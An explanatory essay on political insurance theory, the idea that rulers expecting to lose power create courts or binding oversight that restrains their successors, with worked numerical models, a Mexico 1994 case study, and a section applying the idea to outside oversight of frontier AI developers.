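# Why actors expecting to lose power might accept binding AI oversight

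## Why would anyone in power create an institution that can overrule them?

Political insurance is an explanation of why people in power sometimes create courts and regulators that can overrule them. Rulers who expect to lose office eventually have a reason to limit its powers. They give up some freedom now, but the limits will remain when a rival takes over, leaving the rival less freedom to hurt them. Legal scholars, economists and political scientists developed the idea mainly for constitutional courts, which can strike down laws. It may also bear on whether governments, AI companies and states would accept outside control of artificial intelligence that they could not later cancel, though far less is known about that.

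A government with a secure majority can pass the laws it wants, and voters presumably elected it to do so. A court that can overrule it seems only to get in its way. In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (2001), the law professor J. Mark Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen point out that politicians need both judges and civil servants to carry out policy, and that they readily discipline civil servants who stray. The puzzle is why they would let judges block the programme that won them the election.

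Politicians write constitutions, so an explanation of why they create courts that can overrule them has to show how those politicians benefit. The usual explanation, that courts protect citizens from abuse, shows only why citizens would want them. Citizens are hard to organise and can't watch the drafting closely, so the drafters have plenty of room to serve their own interests, as the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argues (Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*).

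### An example with two parties

Suppose two parties, Blue and Red, compete to govern a country. Blue holds power now, so it is the *incumbent*. If Red wins the next election, it will be the *successor*. Blue is considering creating a constitutional court of nine judges, each serving a single twelve-year term, who could strike down laws and annul ministers' decisions.

The court will constrain Blue straight away. It may throw out Blue's new media law next spring, or hold up a dam that Blue promised to a marginal district. The *premium* is what a limit makes the incumbent give up while still in power. Blue bears it whether or not it ever loses an election, much as a homeowner pays for fire cover in years without a fire. Blue can't know the size of its premium in advance, as a homeowner can, because nobody knows which laws the judges will reject.

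*Severity* is how much Blue would lose if Red took over with nothing to restrain it. It is low if Red would only trim Blue's tax cuts and high if Red would jail Blue's ministers. Multiplying severity by Blue's chance of losing power gives Blue's *demand for insurance*. A party with a modest chance of losing to a vengeful rival may therefore want much more protection than one certain to lose to a mild rival. Whether Blue should buy insurance depends on how its demand compares with the premium.

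None of this helps Blue if Red can abolish the court in its first week, add eleven friendly judges, or ignore the rulings. *Entrenchment* means features that make those moves hard, and Bolivia's 2009 constitution had some. President Evo Morales's party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to adopt the text alone, so it had to bargain with the opposition, which got a limit on how often Morales could run again. Changing even part of the constitution would require two-thirds of the legislature and then a referendum. Verdugo (2017), in *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime*, treats these rules as political insurance. The limit survived a 2016 referendum, in which 51.6% of voters refused to lift it, but the constitutional court set it aside in 2017.

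Blue also has to care whether judges are independent in practice, because a country can have strong legal protections for judges and still have little independence. *De jure* independence is written in law, through provisions such as the twelve-year terms and protected salaries. *De facto* independence is what judges show in practice, for instance by ruling against a government on something it badly wants.

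### Where the idea came from

An earlier theory held that incumbents benefit from independent judges immediately, whether or not they later lose an election. In 1975 the law and economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argued that independent judges make legislative bargains last. Say Blue passes a subsidy for farmers, who support the party in return. The longer the farmers expect the subsidy to last, the more support they will give. If judges bend to whoever is in office, Red can get them to interpret the subsidy away without changing the statute. Judges who stick to the original deal make the subsidy worth more to the farmers, so Blue can ask for more support today.

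But Red can repeal the subsidy, and it will also control the judges' salaries and budget. Ginsburg accepts that courts can stop civil servants from drifting away from a bargain, but not that courts alone can stop a later legislature from cancelling one. In *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) objected instead that keeping judges independent takes cooperation among many legislators and among the judges themselves, and that Landes and Posner had ignored how hard this is. Landes and Posner's argument also depends on judges reading a statute as the politicians who passed it would have wanted, but Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that empirical studies tend not to find this.

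Nearly every government wants people to believe its promises, so that wish can't explain why some governments leave judges alone and others pressure them. *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (Ramseyer 1994) explains the difference by what politicians expect to happen to them. On Ginsburg's reading, politicians who leave judges alone must expect elections to continue and doubt that they will keep winning them. A party that expects to win every election can benefit from obedient judges indefinitely, and a party that expects no more elections has no electoral defeat to insure against.

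*When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) develops this into an "alternating-parties" explanation, using the theory of repeated games, which studies how people behave when they will face each other repeatedly. Rival parties alternate in power, so a loser can expect to return. Blue leaves the judges alone while in office because it wants Red to do the same, and both know that a breach invites retaliation. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson, 2003) likewise describes an independent court as a way for competing parties to enforce mutual restraint, provided the competition is real, the judges are moderate, and the parties are cautious and think ahead.

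Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested the idea in Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) controlled parliament from 1955 to 1993 and could reasonably expect to keep control. The US presidency changes hands often, so presidents tend to appoint fairly young Supreme Court justices to get the most out of life tenure. The LDP, which wasn't worried about losing power, generally appointed justices in their early sixties, who had to retire at 70 and so had little time to change their minds.

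The lower courts are the more telling case. Article 76 of Japan's constitution makes all judges independent, bound only by their conscience and the law, and the LDP had no direct control over them. But an administrative office called the Secretariat moves judges to a new post about every three years. It decides who works in Tokyo, who goes to a provincial branch office, and how fast each judge's pay rises. The Secretariat answers to the Supreme Court, whose justices the LDP had chosen. Ramseyer and Rasmusen tracked the careers of about 400 judges who had ruled in politically charged disputes, such as whether Japan's armed forces were constitutional. Judges who deferred to the ruling party later got better posts than those who did not, and judges who issued orders blocking the national government got worse ones.

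This is good evidence that a court's formal independence can differ from its independence in practice. It is weaker evidence that the LDP's expectation of staying in power was the cause. The same paper gives two other reasons why the LDP had little use for independent judges: its leaders could make credible promises without them, and its local organisations already picked up complaints about misbehaving officials. All three explanations predict the same outcome in Japan, so the Japanese data can't distinguish between them. The claim that politicians pressured the courts is also disputed. The legal scholar John Haley, whom Ramseyer and Rasmusen quote, held that Japan's politicians had long left the courts alone.

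Ramseyer mostly asked why governments put up with judges they already have. Ginsburg turned the idea into a theory of why new constitutional courts appear, first in the 2002 article and then in a book on Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia, *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). The 2002 article models constitution-making as a two-stage game in which the drafters choose the institutions and then compete in an election whose outcome depends partly on chance. A party that expects to be out of power afterwards wants a strong court, while one confident of winning wants a weak court or none. Because constitutions are hard to amend, the winner can't easily undo the choice, which is Ginsburg's answer to the problem of repeal that defeated the farmers' subsidy.

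A court with a few judges also costs less to run than a second house of the legislature, which might protect losers in much the same way. This protection can make a deal possible, because a party that fears losing may sign a constitution with a court when it would have refused to sign one without a court.

Ginsburg's account and the older one make opposite predictions about how strong a court will be when one party dominates. In the older account, courts exist to make the strong party's promises believable, so a more dominant party should mean a stronger court, because smaller parties will insist on protection before they sign. Ginsburg treats courts as insurance, so he would expect the court to be weaker as the party's dominance grows, because a party that expects to govern wants few constraints.

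Writers tend to call two different mechanisms insurance. In the first, parties alternate in power, and restraint lasts because each side can retaliate when its turn comes. In Ginsburg's version, restraint lasts largely because the court is entrenched in the constitution, and a party can gain from the court even if it never governs again. Blue would want to know which mechanism it was relying on, because if Red might win and then stay in power for good, Blue could not credibly threaten to retaliate and would have only entrenchment to protect it.

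Fear of losing might also lead an incumbent to keep the courts obedient. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, argues that in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, political competition reduces independence because weak incumbents need obedient courts more than strong ones do. In the two-party example, if a friendly judge could disqualify Red's candidate, Blue might prefer to avoid the loss rather than insure against it.

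### What a loser may want to protect

Losing power can mean a range of outcomes, some of them mild. According to Verdugo, *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) sorts the risks by three things that an incumbent might insure.

One reason Blue might create such an institution is to protect its policies. Blue has spent eight years building a pension system and would like it to outlast the election. A court that can strike down laws may stop Red from scrapping the system entirely, particularly if Blue has written pension rights into the constitution.

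Blue may also want a fair chance of returning to power. Red could redraw the electoral districts, shut Blue out of broadcasting or change the rules on who may stand. Dixon and Ginsburg use the term power-based insurance for protection against this. It includes provisions that "guarantee basic norms of fair electoral competition", in a phrase Verdugo quotes. A court or an independent electoral commission can enforce such provisions.

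The last is personal safety. Blue's leaders may fear prosecution, exile or worse from a vengeful government, so they need judges and prosecutors who will not take orders from Red. An obedient court won't protect them, since its judges obeyed Blue because Blue controlled their careers, which Red will control after the election.

Blue can recover from some of these losses more easily than others. If Red scraps the pension system, Blue can rebuild it after winning a later election. But if Red rigs the elections, Blue may never win again, which would make its policy losses permanent too. So even a party that cares only about its pension law has a reason to insure its chance of returning to power.

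### What binding oversight of AI would mean

Binding oversight is scrutiny by an outside body that can compel or forbid actions, and the party being overseen cannot cancel it alone. For a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, it could include outside testing of a model that the company has no right to refuse. It could also include a legal duty to report serious incidents, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The overseer might order the company to fix a fault by a certain date. Its strongest power would be to block a model's release or make the company withdraw a model already released.

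A company can voluntarily promise to do most of these things, such as testing its models, publishing the results and holding back anything dangerous. But unlike binding oversight, a voluntary pledge can be rewritten by the company that made it, perhaps just when keeping it becomes expensive.

Even if every company kept its word, voluntary pledges would also fail as insurance, because they bind only those who make them and the insurance is meant to restrain a successor. Suppose Blue promises not to use AI systems to monitor the opposition and keeps that promise until it leaves office. If Red made no such promise, Blue has limited itself but has no protection once Red takes over. The same is true of a developer that limits itself while a rival that may soon overtake it does not. Voluntary commitments can still do some good, for example by showing that a safeguard is practical.

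Oversight can also bind some actors more than others. An ordinary statute that lets a regulator stop a dangerous model binds developers but hardly binds the governing party, which can repeal it with the majority that passed it. The gap between law and practice is likely to appear here too. A regulator with full legal power to test models but no staff who know how has little independence in practice.

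Applying the theory to AI is largely inference. Scholars built it on elections and courts, and there seems to be no published work that applies it to AI at length. Some of the vocabulary carries over easily, since a leading developer or state can be an incumbent and a rival that overtakes it can be a successor. Other parts fit badly. Blue and Red live under one constitution, which will bind whichever of them wins. Two companies in different countries may share no such law, and two rival states have no court above them that can reliably make either one obey. Elections also follow a schedule, so Blue has some idea of when it might need its insurance, whereas a developer can lose its lead at any time, or never.

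## When is the protection worth its price?

Blue has to decide whether to have a court before it knows how the election will go. Ginsburg writes this decision as an inequality in which the designers of a constitution will want judicial review if their demand for insurance exceeds the premium. This leaves out that a court prevents only part of the harm Red could do, and that Red may get rid of the court.

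### One decision, two terms

Suppose Blue considers only this term of office and the next, and can create the court only now. The court will hamper Blue for the rest of this term, and for the next if Blue wins. If Red wins, the court will hamper Red, provided it survives. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Blue's chance of losing power | varies |
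| L | severity: Blue's loss if Red governs without restraint | 10 |
| a | share of that loss a working court prevents | 0.5 |
| s | chance that the court survives Red | 1, then 0.5 |
| c | premium for each term Blue is in office | 1 |
| d | discount factor: the weight Blue gives next term relative to this one | 0.9 |

The unit here is the premium, which is how much the court hampers Blue in a term. A severity of 10 means that an unrestrained Red would hurt Blue ten times as much.

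Blue gains from the court only if it loses office and the court survives, and the gain comes a term from now. Its expected value today is d × p × s × a × L. Blue pays the premium c for this term whatever happens, and pays it again next term if it wins, which adds d(1 − p)c. So Blue should create the court if

d·p·s·a·L > c + d(1 − p)c

If Red can't touch the court (s = 1), the left side is 4.5p and the right side is 1.9 − 0.9p, so the left side is larger once p passes about 0.35. Blue could therefore gain by binding itself even with a nearly two-in-three chance of staying in office. With even odds of losing, it would give up an expected 1.45 for protection worth 2.25. With only a 20% chance of losing, it would give up an expected 1.72 for protection worth 0.9, so it should refuse.

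Suppose Red has a 50% chance of getting rid of the court. This halves the left side, so binding is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.60, and a party that expects to win should no longer do it. If the court's chance of survival is below about 22%, binding isn't worthwhile even for a party that is certain to lose.

A higher chance of losing strengthens the case for the court in two ways. Blue is more likely to need the court's protection, and less likely to be in power and constrained by the court next term. Ginsburg's inequality includes only the first effect.

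Rearranging the condition gives the chance of losing above which the court pays for itself:

p = c(1 + d) / [d(s·a·L + c)]

This formula depends on survival, effectiveness and severity only through their product, s·a·L, so halving the court's chance of survival has the same effect as halving the share of the harm it prevents. A party that fears severe harm can therefore rationally accept a court that is unlikely to survive or would prevent little of that harm. The table shows how likely Blue must be to lose for the court to be worthwhile, with the other values unchanged.

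| Severity | Court certain to survive | 50% chance of surviving | 25% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.94 | never |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Ginsburg's constitution-writers have an easier decision than Blue because they choose the court before the first election under the new constitution, when none of them has a term of unrestrained power to give up. Without this term's premium, the condition becomes p·s·a·L > (1 − p)c, and if the court is certain to survive, the threshold for p falls from 0.35 to about 0.17. Anyone already in power, whether a sitting government or a leading AI developer, still has to count that premium and so faces a harder test.

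### Demand depends on severity as well as odds

A government's demand for insurance depends as much on how severe a loss would be as on how close the election is. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of losing to a rival that would make small changes to its budget, which has a severity of 2. Its demand is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A government in another country has only a 25% chance of losing, but its rival would imprison its leaders, which has a severity of 20. Its demand is 0.25 × 20 = 5.

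If the other values are unchanged and the court is certain to survive, the government facing the close election should never create one. Even if it were sure to lose the election, it would be giving up 1 for protection worth 0.9. The safer government should create one because its threshold is 0.19. Ranking the two governments only by how close their elections are would put them in the wrong order.

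The decision depends on more than the product, though. A 20% chance of losing 20 and an 80% chance of losing 5 both give a demand of 4, and the court is worth 1.8 to either party. But the expected premium is 1.72 for the party that will probably win and only 1.18 for the party that will probably lose, so the likely winner should barely accept the court, while the likely loser should accept it readily.

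Blue can't know how severely Red would treat it, and Red has every reason to sound reasonable before the election. Blue's best guide is probably what happened to the country's earlier leaders. If three of the last six went to prison or into exile after leaving office, Blue's leaders will worry about the same thing even if they are well ahead in the polls.

High severity also makes it more tempting to prevent defeat instead of insuring against it. Suppose severity is 20 and Blue has a 50% chance of losing. A court that is certain to survive leaves Blue better off by about 3.05 after the premium. Closing opposition newspapers might cut Blue's chance of losing to 30%, which would spare it an expected loss of 3.6, before counting the benefits of staying in office. If closing them has few drawbacks for Blue, it is the better option. An independent court would probably block the closures, so Blue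 can't easily have both. The simple inequality leaves this out because it treats the chance of losing as fixed.

Insurance might also make a party more likely to lose. Ginsburg notes that a party protected by a court may campaign less hard, because defeat is less painful. Economists call this moral hazard. It might lead a fully insured driver, for example, to park more carelessly. The effect seems unlikely to matter much in politics, where most candidates badly want to win anyway.

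### The premium isn't fixed

So far we have assumed that every government gives up the same amount in return for a court's protection, which is unrealistic. If Blue is elected to rewrite the tax code and nationalise the railways, it gives a court much more to strike down than Red, which likes the law as it is. Blue can therefore give up a lot by accepting a court that would hardly constrain Red.

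The premium also depends on who the judges are. Ginsburg argues that constitution-writers have more reason to adopt judicial review if they think the judges will be loyal to them, out of shared beliefs or for political reasons. That seems right about the premium, but loyalty also affects other parts of the calculation. Judges who share Blue's beliefs may keep protecting Blue after it loses, but judges who merely obey Blue probably won't. The more openly the judges favour Blue, the more Red will want to get rid of them, which lowers s.

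A court that has already taken sides can reverse the theory's usual prediction. Suppose Blue thinks an unrestrained Red would be catastrophic, with a severity of 20. If the premium is 1 and the court is certain to survive, Blue should accept it once Blue's chance of losing passes 19%. But suppose the judges dislike Blue's whole programme, and their rulings would leave Blue worse off by 5 each term. Blue should then accept only if its chance of losing is at least 70%. If those judges would also prevent only a tenth of the harm from Red, instead of half, Blue should refuse however likely it is to lose. So in a bitterly divided country, the party most afraid of losing may also be the most eager to weaken the court.

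### Restraint between rivals who will meet again

In the two-term model, Blue takes s as given. In reality, s depends on whether Red decides after the election to put up with the court. Ginsburg recognises that each party wants the constitutional bargain to hold while nobody knows who will win, but that the winner may then want to break it.

In Stephenson's account, mutual restraint lets a bargain like this last without anyone being forced to keep it. His three conditions are enough competition, a moderate court, and parties that are risk-averse and care about the future. The example below uses invented figures and simplifies how parties and judges behave, but it shows why each condition matters.

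In each term, Blue and Red divide one unit of political benefits. Without restraint, the winner takes 1 and the loser gets 0. If both respect the court, the winner takes 0.7 and the loser keeps 0.3. If either defies the court, restraint ends permanently.

Each party's satisfaction is the square root of its share, a standard way to represent risk aversion. Restraint raises a loser's share from 0 to 0.3, which raises its satisfaction from 0 to 0.55. A winner gives up the same 0.3, but its satisfaction falls only from 1 to 0.84 as its share drops from 1 to 0.7.

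Suppose Blue is in office and wins half of all elections. If it ignores the court, it gains 0.16 this term, but in each later term it can expect 0.5 instead of the 0.69 that restraint would have given it, a loss of 0.19. With a discount factor of d per term, next term's loss counts at d, the one after at d², and so on, so the later losses add up to 0.19 × d/(1 − d). Blue should respect the court if that total is at least 0.16, which requires d to be about 0.46 or more. If a term lasts four years, Blue only has to value next year at about 82% of this year, which most parties can probably do.

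#### Competition

If Blue wins 70% of elections, restraint raises its expected satisfaction only from 0.70 to 0.75 a term. Blue then has much less to lose by ending the bargain, and will keep it only if its discount factor is at least about 0.77. If Blue wins more than about 77% of elections, it is better off without restraint even in the long run, so it won't respect the court however patient it is.

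Red, which wins the other 30%, would keep the bargain with a discount factor as low as 0.33. But the bargain needs both parties, so it is easiest to sustain when they are evenly matched and gets harder as either becomes more likely to win.

The competition also has to last. Suppose both parties know that after the next election, a change in the population will let Blue win nine elections in ten. Blue will then have no reason to respect the court. Red expects this, so it gains nothing by holding back now, and restraint may collapse while the parties are still evenly matched. A party that could make its victory permanent by defying the court has even less reason to hold back.

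#### A moderate court

A court can ask too much of the winner. The next table shows how patient a party has to be to keep the bargain, for different shares of the unit that the court saves for the loser.

| Loser's share under restraint | Discount factor needed by a party that wins 50% | Needed by a party that wins 70% | Share of wins above which a party never keeps the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
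| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 71% |

Evenly matched parties would like a court that splits everything equally, if they could trust each other to respect it. But a winner is most tempted to ignore that kind of court. A court that reserves only a tenth for the loser is much easier to sustain, and gives the loser much less protection.

Parties find a biased court harder to live with than a strict one. Suppose the judges hold Blue to 0.5 when it governs but let Red take 0.85 when Red governs. Even if Blue wins half the time, it will respect the court only if its discount factor is at least about 0.86, while Red needs only 0.20. Red will sincerely defend the judges' independence, while Blue will be tempted to get rid of them.

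#### Risk aversion

If the parties don't mind risk, this bargain fails. A party that wins half the time averages half a unit per term with or without restraint, so by respecting the court it would give up 0.3 today and gain nothing later. A party that wins less than half the time might still keep the bargain, but its rival then wins more than half and will break it.

Ginsburg, however, says insurance can appeal even to parties that are indifferent to risk. In his example, a risk-averse party would take a sure year in government over a one-in-four chance of four years. A party indifferent to risk wouldn't care which it got, because both average one year. He argues that this party would still value judicial review, because it will more likely than not be out of power.

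The two positions are compatible because Ginsburg relies on entrenchment, which protects a loser whether or not the winner likes the arrangement, while the repeated game requires that even a party that usually wins benefit from it.

The example also assumes a fixed prize, so whatever the court takes from the winner goes to the loser. But imprisoning Blue's leaders could hurt Blue far more than it benefits Red. A court that prevents this makes the parties better off in total, and then even parties that are indifferent to risk might keep the bargain. The two-term model already includes this effect, because Blue loses only 1 a term under the court while it governs and avoids a loss of 5 if Red wins.

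#### Concern for the future

A party may care about elections twenty years from now, but its leader may be 70 and planning to retire. If the leader decides, the discount factor could be far below what the party's long-term interest justifies. Fear of prosecution might offset this, since a retiring leader will soon be out of power and has a personal reason to want honest judges.

The bargain also depends on how long retaliation lasts. The threat to end restraint forever after one breach is a strong deterrent, but real parties may not carry it out. If they returned to restraint after a single unrestrained term, an evenly matched party would need a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.46 to keep the bargain. A party that wins 70% of the time would break it however patient it was.

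#### What the example leaves out

In this example, the odds of winning stay the same from one election to the next, whatever the parties do. A real party that captured the broadcasters or redrew the electoral districts would change those odds. The judges in the example also have no aims of their own and are only a rule for dividing the unit.

In the model, the parties can also see every breach perfectly, but real breaches are often arguable. Blue might cut the court's budget during a recession and say that every department took the same cut. Stephenson cites research on repeated games in which players observe one another's moves imperfectly, and such uncertainty makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that in one term out of ten, a party that kept the bargain appears to have broken it, and its rival retaliates. The discount factor an evenly matched party needs then rises from 0.46 to 0.51,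 and for a party that wins 70% of the time it rises from 0.77 to 0.85.

This may best explain why the parties in the example need a court at all. The arithmetic doesn't require one, since Blue and Red could hold back and watch each other. But they would often disagree about whether a particular law went too far, and a public ruling gives them a common answer. If the government then ignores the ruling, everyone can tell that it has broken the bargain. The court can do this only while both sides think it reasonably fair, which is another reason its moderation matters.

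### Competition without an insurance motive

Competition can make judges more independent even if no politician is thinking about insurance. Boston, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, model three legislators and a court that favours some reform. Voting for the reform carries a penalty whether or not it passes. A legislator who wants it gets the full benefit only if it passes and she is re-elected. She gets a smaller benefit if the court brings the reform about, or if it passes and she loses her seat.

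Suppose, for illustration, that the full benefit is 1, the smaller benefit is 0.6, her loss from voting for the reform is 0.3, and her vote is decisive. If she leaves the reform to the court, she gets 0.6. If she votes for it, she gets 0.6 plus 0.4 times her chance of re-election, minus 0.3, so voting for it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%. Few legislators in a competitive system are that safe, so more is left for judges to decide. A legislature that struggles to pass laws will also struggle to punish judges for their decisions.

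Boston and colleagues give the example of the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred US federal recognition of same-sex marriages. The Democratic Party opposed the act in its 2008 platform. In 2009 a repeal bill with 120 co-sponsors died in a House subcommittee, although Democrats held 256 House seats and 59 of the 100 Senate seats. Supporters of repeal turned to the courts, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the act.

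In this account, judicial independence is a by-product of legislative gridlock. The model starts with a court already in place whose policies legislators can't reverse, so it explains how an existing court gains room to act but not why anyone would create one. It therefore isn't a full replacement for the insurance theory, and Boston and colleagues don't regard their results as evidence against that theory. But it does mean that finding independent judges in politically competitive countries isn't enough to show that politicians there wanted insurance.

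### Deciding after the defeat

A *lame duck* is an officeholder or legislature that has lost an election but still holds power for a short time. Suppose Blue has lost and Red takes over in ten weeks. Blue's chance of losing power is now 100%, and it gives up almost nothing by creating a court, because the court can hamper it for only ten weeks. If being hampered for a four-year term is a loss of 1, ten weeks is a loss of about 0.05. With the earlier values, Blue gains from creating the court even if the court's chance of surviving is only slightly above 1%.

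A lame duck should therefore be eager to create almost any institution that might restrain its successor. But Red, the successor, hasn't agreed to be restrained. Before the election the parties were behind a *veil of uncertainty*, meaning that they had to choose rules without knowing whether they would be strong or weak under them, so a court might have protected either party. Now everyone knows that the court will restrain Red first. Blue never governed under the court itself, so Red doesn't owe Blue any restraint in return.

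When Red takes office, it will decide for itself whether to keep the court. Suppose it faces the same figures Blue did, and the court will survive if Red leaves it alone. If Red has a 50% chance of losing the next election, it should keep the court, because it gains 2.25 from the court and loses 1.45. Blue's selfish reasons for creating the court don't affect this calculation. But if Red has only a 20% chance of losing, it would be better off by 0.82 without the court. The court will then survive only if Red would lose more than that by abolishing it, perhaps in votes or in concessions to get an amendment passed, and entrenchment is meant to ensure that it would.

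A lame duck is badly placed to provide it. Changing a constitution usually takes more than a simple majority, and a party that has just lost may need Red's votes. An ordinary statute is easier to pass, but Red can repeal it just as easily. Blue may be tempted to make up for this by filling the court with its friends. Red might otherwise have kept the court, but if the friendly judges double Red's premium to 2, Red will want to abolish it even with a 50% chance of losing, because Red would be giving up 2.9 for protection worth at most 2.25.

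An incumbent might still prefer to wait until after the election, because it avoids the premium if it wins and can create the court before leaving office if it loses. Suppose Blue has a 60% chance of losing, and a court agreed with Red before the election would have an 80% chance of surviving. Creating the court early is worth 0.80 to Blue after subtracting the premium. Waiting is worth more only if a court created after the defeat would have at least about a 31% chance of surviving. If that chance were 10%, waiting would be worth only 0.24. Blue's best choice therefore depends mostly on how much Red's agreement improves the court's chances, which can't be calculated from either model.

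## Which governments facing defeat created independent courts?

In December 1994 Mexico's ruling party gave the Supreme Court new powers to strike down laws. The party had won a presidential election four months earlier and would not lose one for another five and a half years. Davis (2024) opens *The "Case" for Independent Courts* with this reform as an example of an authoritarian ruler insuring himself against losing power. The court did later protect the party, but it is much harder to establish whether the party strengthened the court out of fear of defeat.

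### Mexico's 1994 reform

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico since 1929, and the president led both the country and the party. Supreme Court justices had life tenure but stayed only about ten years on average. Many wanted a better political job afterwards, and rulings that pleased the PRI helped them get one. The court could protect a citizen from an unconstitutional law, but the law still applied to everyone else.

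*Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (Finkel 2005) argues that by 1994 the PRI could no longer count on staying in power. Its share of the presidential vote had fallen from 71% in 1982 to 50.3% in 1988 and 48.7% in 1994. It no longer had the two-thirds of the lower house it needed to amend the constitution alone. The National Action Party (PAN), a right-wing opposition party, had begun to win state governorships. The PRI also had reason to think the consequences of defeat would be severe, because a successor would inherit the almost unchecked presidency the PRI had built.

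These figures show that the PRI was weaker, but Finkel has less evidence of what its leaders expected. She quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article about the party's troubles as though it appeared a month after the election, but it is dated 13 July 1994, before Mexico voted on 21 August. She also quotes the PAN's chairman, who aimed to win Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000, but the quotation comes from a newspaper report of November 1995, almost a year after the reform.

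Ernesto Zedillo, the new president, gave up a good deal of power on paper. A third of a legislature's members could now ask the court to annul a law the legislature had passed. Governments at every level, including cities, could ask it to settle disputes over their powers. A new judicial council, with only one member chosen by the president, would appoint and promote lower-court judges.

But Zedillo also limited how much the court could constrain the PRI while it governed. The court needed eight of its eleven justices to annul a law, and legislators had only 30 days after a law's publication to challenge it, so they could not challenge any law the PRI had already passed. The court could not review election laws until another reform in 1996. In disputes between governments, it could void a measure for everyone only if a higher level of government had challenged a lower one. The PRI still ran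 the federal government while its rivals held some states and cities, so this rule helped the party immediately, whether or not it ever lost the presidency.

Zedillo removed all 26 justices and chose the candidates for a smaller court of eleven. For later vacancies, the president would send the Senate three names, and the Senate would choose one by a two-thirds vote, which the PRI then had enough seats to win on its own. The president could pick a justice alone if the Senate rejected two lists (Cortez Salinas and Salazar Rebolledo, 2019, *La construcción de la independencia y del poder de la Suprema Corte*).

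The new justices would leave in stages, two in each of 2003, 2006, 2009 and 2011, and the last three in 2015. Unless some died or resigned, at least seven of Zedillo's justices would stay on the court for the entire six-year term of whoever won the presidency in 2000. A party seeking insurance against defeat would want this, but staggered terms are also a common way to keep any one president from filling a court.

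Zedillo needed the PAN's votes in the lower house, and the PAN used them to make the court stronger. His draft required 45% of a legislature's members to challenge a law, and the PAN got this lowered to 33%. The PAN also got the number of presidential appointees to the judicial council cut from two to one. A PAN member became attorney general, and Finkel reports that at least four of the new justices, including the chief justice, sympathised with the party.

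In 1998, the PRI lost its first major case before the court it had made independent. PRI legislators in the state of Quintana Roo expected their party to come first in the next election with less than 40% of the vote, so they passed a law giving the leading party a majority of the seats. Legislators from the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) challenged the law, and all eleven justices voted to strike it down. In August 2000, weeks after the PRI had lost the presidency, the court ordered Zedillo to give Congress bank records for an investigation into illegal funding of PRI campaigns, including his own, and he complied.

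The PRI benefited from this insurance under his successor, Vicente Fox of the PAN. In 2001 Fox issued a decree that would have let large companies sell surplus electricity to the state, as part of energy reform, one of his main aims. PRI and PRD legislators challenged the decree using the powers the PRI had created in 1994, and in April 2002 the court struck it down by eight votes to three, the minimum majority required. However, Mexico overhauled its judiciary again in 2024, a reform whose risks scholars discussed with Judicature International.

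### Insurance or legitimacy?

The court helped the PRI in 2002, but this doesn't show that Zedillo wanted such help in 1994. Silvia Inclán Oseguera argues in *Judicial Reform in Mexico* (2009) that he was trying to make his own government legitimate.

Her main objection is that the reform came too early to fit Finkel's theory, under which a ruling party should delay reform as long as it can, so that independent courts constrain it for as short a time as possible. Zedillo sent his bill to Congress within a week of taking office, when he had recently won an election and had six years left to govern. If the PRI had been worried about losing, it had better reasons to act after its vote collapsed in 1988 or before the uncertain election of 1994.

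Inclán Oseguera also interviewed 15 people who had taken part in the reform or watched it closely, and 13 of them rejected the idea that the reformers were thinking about the elections of 1997 and 2000. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because she did the interviews between September 2000 and February 2002, after the results of both elections were known, and people who helped design a reform may prefer not to describe it as self-protection.

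In her account, the parts of the reform served different purposes. The promise of reform helped the PRI win votes in 1994, after a gunman had killed its original presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, and many Mexicans believed that powerful criminals went unpunished. Replacing the justices let Zedillo avoid being associated with a court that the press had linked to corruption. Domingo (2000) likewise describes a more open press that often reported on the justice system's failings, and growing pressure on the state to deliver the rule of law.

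Inclán Oseguera thinks the court's new powers solved a problem for the presidency. When governors and mayors all belonged to the PRI, the president could settle their disputes as head of the party. By 1992 opposition parties governed two states and 133 of about 2,400 municipalities, and their politicians had no reason to accept a PRI president's decisions in such disputes. Zedillo said that handing these disputes to the courts would strengthen the presidency.

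Cortez Salinas and Salazar Rebolledo reject both explanations. They doubt that a campaign promise could restore trust in a court with such a long record of obedience, and they find little evidence that the court faced a special crisis of credibility in 1994. They agree with Inclán Oseguera that nobody could have foreseen the PRI's defeats, since it had just beaten the PAN by 23 points. They think the PRI was strong enough to write a reform that suited it, one that let Zedillo choose a whole court and look like a liberal reformer abroad. This explains the limits on the court's powers well, but it is less convincing about the powers themselves, because a president who already controlled appointments could have replaced the justices without letting the new ones annul laws.

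The objection that defeat was unforeseeable also holds the insurance theory to too strict a standard, because a party can want insurance against a defeat it doesn't expect. In the earlier two-party example, a party facing a severe enough loss should accept a secure court once its chance of losing passes 19%. PRI leaders could have thought they would probably win in 2000 and still have wanted protection.

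Waiting would also have weakened the PRI's bargaining position. In 1994 the party needed only a few dozen opposition votes in the lower house and could set most of the terms, but in 1997 it lost its majority there. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against Finkel's claim that ruling parties delay as long as possible than against insurance as a motive.

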